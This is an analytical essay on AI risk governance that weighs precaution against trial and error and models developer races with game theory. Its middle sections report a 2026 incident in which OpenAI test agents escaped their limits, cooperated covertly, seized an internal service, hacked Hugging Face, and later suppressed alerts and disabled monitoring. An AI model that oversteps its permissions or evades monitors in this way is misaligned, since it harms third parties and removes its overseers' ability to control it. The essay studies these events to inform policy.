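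Trial and error also produces wealth and knowledge, which protect people from dangers that nobody predicted. Earthquakes of the same strength usually kill far fewer people in rich countries than in poor ones. Wildavsky still favoured anticipation when experts understood a hazard well and knew how to prevent it.

Supporters of precaution don't want to wait for proof of harm. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stricter versions of the precautionary principle require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this would rule out almost everything, including the precautions. Banning a new medicine, for example, might lead to deaths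 that the medicine would have prevented.

Wildavsky's argument is weakest where a single error could do irreversible harm. He expected many small trials to reveal most dangers before they became large, which is reasonable if early failures resemble later ones. Aviation learns from its past failures in this way. For the officers at Volk Field, however, any lessons from an accidental war would have come too late.

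### When delay costs more than action

Kolt and colleagues suggest basing the choice between waiting and precaution on how the harm grows. If it spreads through a network, the damage from delay multiplies, while the burden of acting early often only adds up month by month. They draw on research into pandemics. Closing a border is most useful before a disease has arrived, when officials know least about it, so the case for strong measures can weaken as the evidence improves.

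Suppose a regulator suspects that a product is dangerous and needs several months to find out. Restricting it in the meantime would prevent the harm but cost $20 million a month. Without a restriction, the product would cause $1 million of damage in the first month. The table shows the total cost by the end of the investigation, in millions of dollars.

| Length of investigation | Restrict at once | Wait, if harm doubles every month | Wait, if harm stays the same |
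|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 months | 120 | 63 | 6 |
| 8 months | 160 | 255 | 8 |
| 12 months | 240 | 4,095 | 12 |

If the harm doubles, waiting is cheaper for up to seven months and then rapidly becomes much more expensive. With a 12-month investigation, the restriction is worthwhile even if the chance that the danger is real is only 6 per cent, since 6 per cent of $4,095 million is about $246 million. If the harm does not spread, waiting is cheaper however long the investigation takes, even if the regulator is certain that the product is dangerous.

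Damage cannot keep doubling forever. A computer virus, for instance, runs out of vulnerable machines. If the damage stopped growing after six months, waiting a year would cost $255 million, only slightly more than the restriction would. The cost of the restriction can also multiply, because restricting one technology may hold back others that depend on it. The calculation also assumes that the regulator can still stop the harm after the investigation. If the regulator cannot, the case for acting early is stronger.

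Kolt and colleagues would tighten safety requirements for AI when a test's interim results reveal a dangerous ability, without waiting for a study of exactly how likely the harm is. They think precaution is most justified for AI systems with many connections to other systems. By the same reasoning, a regulator could usually gather evidence before acting on a faulty program that a single company uses to sort its invoices.

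### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument much like Wildavsky's. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because firms need time to reorganise their work around a new tool and are slow to trust it with important tasks. This pace would give people time to notice and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect reports of incidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences that work whatever tools an attacker has. They oppose confining powerful models to a few companies because they think this restriction would be hard to enforce and would make society depend on those companies never failing.

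According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related case by comparing AI safeguards with the seat belts, traffic laws and better roads that made cars safe enough for widespread use. The comparison is less reassuring than they intended, because road accidents had killed well over a million Americans by the time the United States required seat belts in new cars in 1968. Society could withstand those deaths and slowly learn from them because a crash in one city does not cause crashes in others.

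Critics doubt that every AI failure would be so limited. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot protect humanity from extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's models for hidden flaws, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Such estimates are personal judgments, since there is no record of similar events to base them on.

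The two sides disagree mainly about whether smaller warnings would come before a disaster, and whether defences that stopped a weaker system would also stop a stronger one. The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence on both points.

### How OpenAI missed its warnings

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking skills, without some of the safeguards in its public products. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack with enough dates to reconstruct how the company responded.

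| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, then rebuild it with tighter restrictions |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
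| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to suspect its own agents; it stops the tests and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first warning and the day OpenAI understood what it meant, and even then OpenAI learned part of what had happened from the victim, Hugging Face. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, it found that Hugging Face had already done so during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

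Some of this fits Perrow's theory. OpenAI had set up the internal service partly so that agents would not need to contact the outside world, but the agents used it to get out. Another safeguard then hindered Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that the safety limits on other companies' models stopped his team from using them to analyse the attack, so it switched to an open model. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders benefit when powerful models are widely available, although Wolf acknowledged that attackers can benefit too.

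But the failure was not tightly coupled, because OpenAI had weeks to step in. The case looks more like the neglected warning from Davis-Besse than the confusion in the control room at Three Mile Island. The staff who repaired the service in early July treated the problem largely as a software fault, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that agents in separate tests were cooperating. The agents had a new way to exchange messages one day after the tests resumed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company later described the attack as a failure of alignment (making models do what their developers intend) as much as of security. Different teams handled alignment and security, and the early signs did not clearly belong to either.

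Kolt and colleagues' argument would have supported stopping the test on 27 June. A pause would have done limited harm, delaying some results by a few days. But the agents were sharing what they learned, so a discovery by one could quickly reach many. The choice was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight, because security staff see many alerts that turn out to be harmless.

The incident also weakens the idea that slow adoption will provide time to learn. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Altman still defends releasing models step by step, because some dangers appear only in real use. But the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it could harm another company without any customer adopting it.

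### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and began using automated monitors to read the agents' reasoning and actions. Serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the precautionary principle on a small scale, because staff now need a reason to continue, which they did not in June. If a pause cost $50,000 and a missed attack $50 million, pausing would be worthwhile as long as more than one alert in 1,000 was genuine. The company is also specifying who can pause a test, notify victims and allow work to resume. It halted all training of the research model and later paused some other training.

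According to OpenAI, the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with the benefit of hindsight. The monitors may also not be independent enough. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that in October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested their power to stop a system, since an untested power may not work.

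Other developers also learned from the case. Anthropic searched its own test records and voluntarily disclosed the break-ins it found, much as pilots voluntarily report near misses. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel examined the attack and found that stopping it gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

### Who investigates, and who pays

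OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the attack, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the warnings in May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's own report also includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did but much less about why people let them continue, which may be more useful to another laboratory that wants to avoid the same mistake.

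A court may answer this question, because California sued OpenAI on 16 November after an investigation by its attorney general, Rob Bonta. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risks it took. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports a further allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 public. None of these claims has gone to trial yet. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG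 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

If the figures are right, the investigation uncovered dozens of incidents that voluntary disclosure had not. But lawsuits may lead developers to record less and publish less of it. American aviation law reduces this conflict by barring the safety board's conclusions about the cause of a crash from lawsuits for damages, though victims' families can still sue using other evidence. The United States has no equivalent board for AI, so the public has to rely on what companies choose to publish and what prosecutors can force them to hand over.

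## Which AI risks need a central authority?

A court in California can make OpenAI more careful, but it has no power over a careless developer in another country. That limit hardly matters for tasks where one capable participant can protect everyone, but it does matter where a single careless participant can undo everyone else's work.

### Total effort, the weakest link and the best effort

The economist Scott Barrett distinguished these cases in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), and developed the idea in a book the following year. A global public good benefits every country, including those that pay nothing towards it, so each has a reason to let others pay. A government can tax its people and punish those who break the law, but no world government can do this to countries, so an international agreement has to give its members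 their own reasons to comply.

Some public goods depend on *total effort*. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that any country avoids emitting helps to slow climate change. General research on AI safety is similar, since any laboratory can use a method that another has published. Companies will probably do too little of this research because their competitors share the benefit, but a little is still useful, and any government can pay for more without waiting for others.

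Other public goods depend on the *weakest link*. Smallpox threatened every country until the last one had eliminated it. Eradication may have depended on a lull in Sudan's civil war, which the World Health Organization (WHO) had no power to bring about. Preventing the release or theft of dangerous AI models also depends on the weakest link. Suppose five developers have models that could help someone design a pandemic virus, and each has a 98 per cent chance of keeping its model secure for a year. The chance that all five succeed is about 90 per cent (0.98⁵). If one developer neglects security and its chance falls to 70 per cent, the chance that all five succeed falls to about 65 per cent, and perfect security at the other four would raise it only to 70 per cent.

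With a *best-effort* good, one success is enough. The United States had enough to gain from polio vaccines to develop them for itself, and other countries could then use them. A shared defence against AI attacks, such as a program that finds and repairs flaws in common software, could work the same way. If the program cost $5 billion and were worth $6 billion to the United States, the country would have reason to build it alone. If it were worth only $3 billion to the United States and $1 billion to each of five other countries, the six would have to share the cost, as European countries do for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Rich countries might still neglect flaws in software that only poor countries use, just as medical research has neglected tropical diseases.

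Divided or voluntary governance is therefore unlikely to be enough when one careless participant can harm everyone, the others cannot make up for it by being careful, and a participant gains from being careless even if everyone else is careful. Without that gain, participants may only need assurance that the others will be careful too.

### Two developers in a race

A simple game between two developers, A and B, shows the difference. Suppose each earns $10 billion a year if both slow down to make their models safer. If only one speeds up, it takes $4 billion of business from the other. But each developer that speeds up also raises the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and this added risk costs A and B an expected $3 billion each.

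A developer that speeds up gains $1 billion whatever the other does, because it wins or protects $4 billion of business and adds $3 billion of risk. The other developer loses $7 billion. If both speed up, each earns $4 billion instead of $10 billion. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and when the players meet only once, leaving them to decide separately is "fatal to the collective good" (Barrett, 1999). The table shows A's earnings in billions of dollars, first in this race and then under two changes.

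| | Race | Race with a $2 billion penalty for speeding up | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A speeds up, B slows down | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| A slows down, B speeds up | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both speed up | 4 | 2 | 4 |

With the penalty, A does better by slowing down, no matter what B does. Any penalty above $1 billion would have this effect if the authority always caught the offender. If it caught only one offender in four, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion.

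Reciprocity can work without a central authority. Barrett describes an agreement that takes effect only if both countries join, and that each keeps only as long as the other does. In the race, a developer that secretly speeds up gains $1 billion a year until the other notices and speeds up too. After that, the first developer earns $6 billion a year less than it would under the agreement. The prospect of that loss is a strong deterrent if the other developer can check what the first is doing. But if a year's head start gave the first developer a lead that nobody could overcome, the retaliation would come too late.

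The threat of retaliation is also less believable in a larger group. If one of ten developers speeds up and the others share the $4 billion loss of business, each of the nine still earns about $6.6 billion by staying slow. If all nine retaliate, each of the ten developers faces $30 billion in expected costs and a net loss of $20 billion. The nine are better off as a group tolerating the cheat, but each of them can see that it could cheat too. A penalty that falls only on the cheat, such as losing access to chips or customers, avoids this problem.

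In the assurance game, speeding up alone wins only $2 billion of business, because some of the slower developer's former customers distrust the faster one and buy from neither. Each developer then wants to match the other's choice. With these figures, a developer should slow down once it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Inspections or open records could provide that confidence without a penalty.

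In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could save time by neglecting safety, and found that the danger rose when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to neglect safety to catch up. Inspectors would therefore do better to report whether a developer is keeping its promises than how capable its latest model is.

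The game also leaves out everyone except the two developers. They might agree on a pace that suits them but is too dangerous for the public, or use an agreement about safety to avoid competing. American competition law may forbid such agreements between rivals, which is another reason developers may need a government's help to slow down together.

### What developers said and did in 2026

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) examines why promises of safety coexist with faster AI development. One possible reason is that developers are in a race, so each can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still gain by speeding up.

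In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow the improvement of its most advanced models. The same month, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also said that developers could not slow down alone. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei thought democracies could slow down only to a limited extent because they felt they had to stay ahead of China, and he considered the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.

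These statements fit the prisoners' dilemma, but they are weak evidence for it. A company gives up nothing by saying that everyone should slow down, and a company in the lead would benefit if its competitors did. Developers also did not all agree. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

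Two companies also paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of one kind of training until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training exercises. In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models more widely, then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in tests.

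Developers can slow down alone in some circumstances. The August pauses followed break-ins by the companies' own agents, which probably led the companies to expect more harm to themselves if they carried on. If A's expected loss from speeding up rises from $3 billion to $5 billion, A does better to slow down whatever B does. Once new safeguards reduce that loss, A has a reason to race again. The pauses lasted weeks and covered only some work, so they do not show that a company would give up its lead to protect other people.

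A long pause would also be expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with such commitments needs income from new models to pay for them.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government could penalize developers in the United States, but it has not chosen to control their pace. The White House Accord is voluntary, and at a summit in Shenzhen in November President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.) On 20 November he announced that he and President Xi Jinping would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*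 (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Their leaders then agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. Neither side wants to start a conflict by mistake, so the situation is close to an assurance game and the agreement needs no penalty.

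The planned US-China AI incident channel needs rules. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would staff each end. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. No US federal law requires this of AI developers in general.

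Military AI is more like the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep a person involved in any major military operation. But an army that lets AI decide can act faster than its opponent, so each side may be tempted to break the promise, especially in a war. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

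Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought a treaty to control AI like a weapon was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What the UN panel can do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members assess research on AI's benefits and dangers but do not prescribe policy. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. In September, the panel examined the attack by OpenAI's agents in its first brief on a particular subject. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel also warned in the brief that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them.

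A reliable assessment is partly a best-effort good, because governments everywhere can use it once one group has produced it. The panel can therefore be useful without American support, but it cannot inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. The expert panels under the Montreal Protocol had more influence because governments had already agreed on a way to turn their findings into binding limits.

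### Limits that inspectors could check

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with such limits. Any developer that wanted to train a model above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

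Inspectors could look for large training runs by counting chips and measuring electricity use. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training often achieves about 40 per cent of that. With 100,000 of these chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take this long:

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A site of that size uses more than 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. But if the computation needed for the same capability halved every eight months, then three years later 5,000 chips could do the job in 26 days. Inspectors would then have many more sites to check. They would also have to find out what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and developers would not want to reveal their methods. Secret training also leaves no trace like the atmospheric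 CFCs that exposed secret production.

A treaty would also need a penalty, and losing access to advanced chips could be a powerful one because so few companies make them. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States tightened its limits on China's access, including to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But the United States withholds its best chips whether or not China restrains its AI development. The limits may slow China down, but they would give it a reason to slow down voluntarily only if the United States offered to relax them in return for restraint that it could verify.

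### The case for a world body

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of trade and environmental agreements in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single body can have great influence. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. A single body is also cheaper for small countries, which cannot send experts to dozens of separate meetings. Powerful countries also find it harder to move a negotiation to whichever organisation suits them, as rich countries did with intellectual property despite developing countries' objections.

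For a weakest-link danger, a single decision also prevents the most permissive regulator from setting the level of risk for everyone. Suppose ten national regulators each review a model that would be disastrous if anyone could download it, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving it by mistake. If the developer needs only one approval to publish the model's weights, the chance of a disaster is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). With a single world regulator that had the same 10 per cent chance of error, it would be 10 per cent.

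Some tasks don't need a body with that much power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers separate organisations for setting standards, carrying out safety research and developing advanced AI for shared use. Countries could set up the last two without everyone taking part, but the standards would achieve little if the most reckless developer could ignore them.

### The case against

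The same arithmetic shows the harm a world regulator can do by being too strict. If a model is safe and would help doctors find new medicines, ten independent regulators will almost never all refuse it by mistake. A single regulator with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing it would deprive the whole world of it 10 per cent of the time. Every country would also depend on the same safety tests, so one faulty test could lead to the wrong decision everywhere, with no different test in use that might reveal the fault.

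A body that could stop training anywhere would be unusually powerful. The people who controlled it could exempt their own country's projects while holding back rival countries, and any company they allowed to continue might face little competition. Someone who objected to its decision could not try another country, as they could with a national regulator.

Companies might also gain control of a central authority, since a single body gives lobbyists one place to concentrate their effort. Cihon and colleagues give the example of undue corporate influence at the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic. Dividing authority would only partly solve this, because powerful companies can afford to send people to every meeting while smaller groups cannot. But if a single body fails, no other organisation is ready to take over, and its failure may discourage governments from trying again.

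Negotiations would probably be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. A later round of trade talks, with 125 participants, took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations over AI to be especially difficult because a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments. Rules that expire unless members renew them could make a body easier to correct, but they would not speed up the first agreement. Chesterman argues that major international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. When governments discussed AI at the UN in 2024, they had little interest in an ambitious new body and little money for one.

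Some countries may not join an international agreement on AI, or may ignore its rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the WHO's system for reporting disease outbreaks as a model for governing AI, but Barrett's account of the 2003 SARS epidemic shows the weaknesses of that system. China concealed the outbreak, and the rules did not require it to report SARS because they covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Governments have since broadened the rules, but they still rely on countries to report honestly. An agreement can attract more members by requiring less of them, as the 2015 Paris climate agreement did so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. But a weak limit on dangerous AI models would be of little use even if every country accepted it.

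A strict agreement between the United States and China would be a more realistic start than a world body. Nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries, and Barrett's theory suggests that two parties can threaten each other more credibly than a large group can. As training becomes cheaper, more countries will be able to build dangerous models and the agreement will need more members. It would therefore be easiest to design now, although the two governments still disagree about whether they need it.
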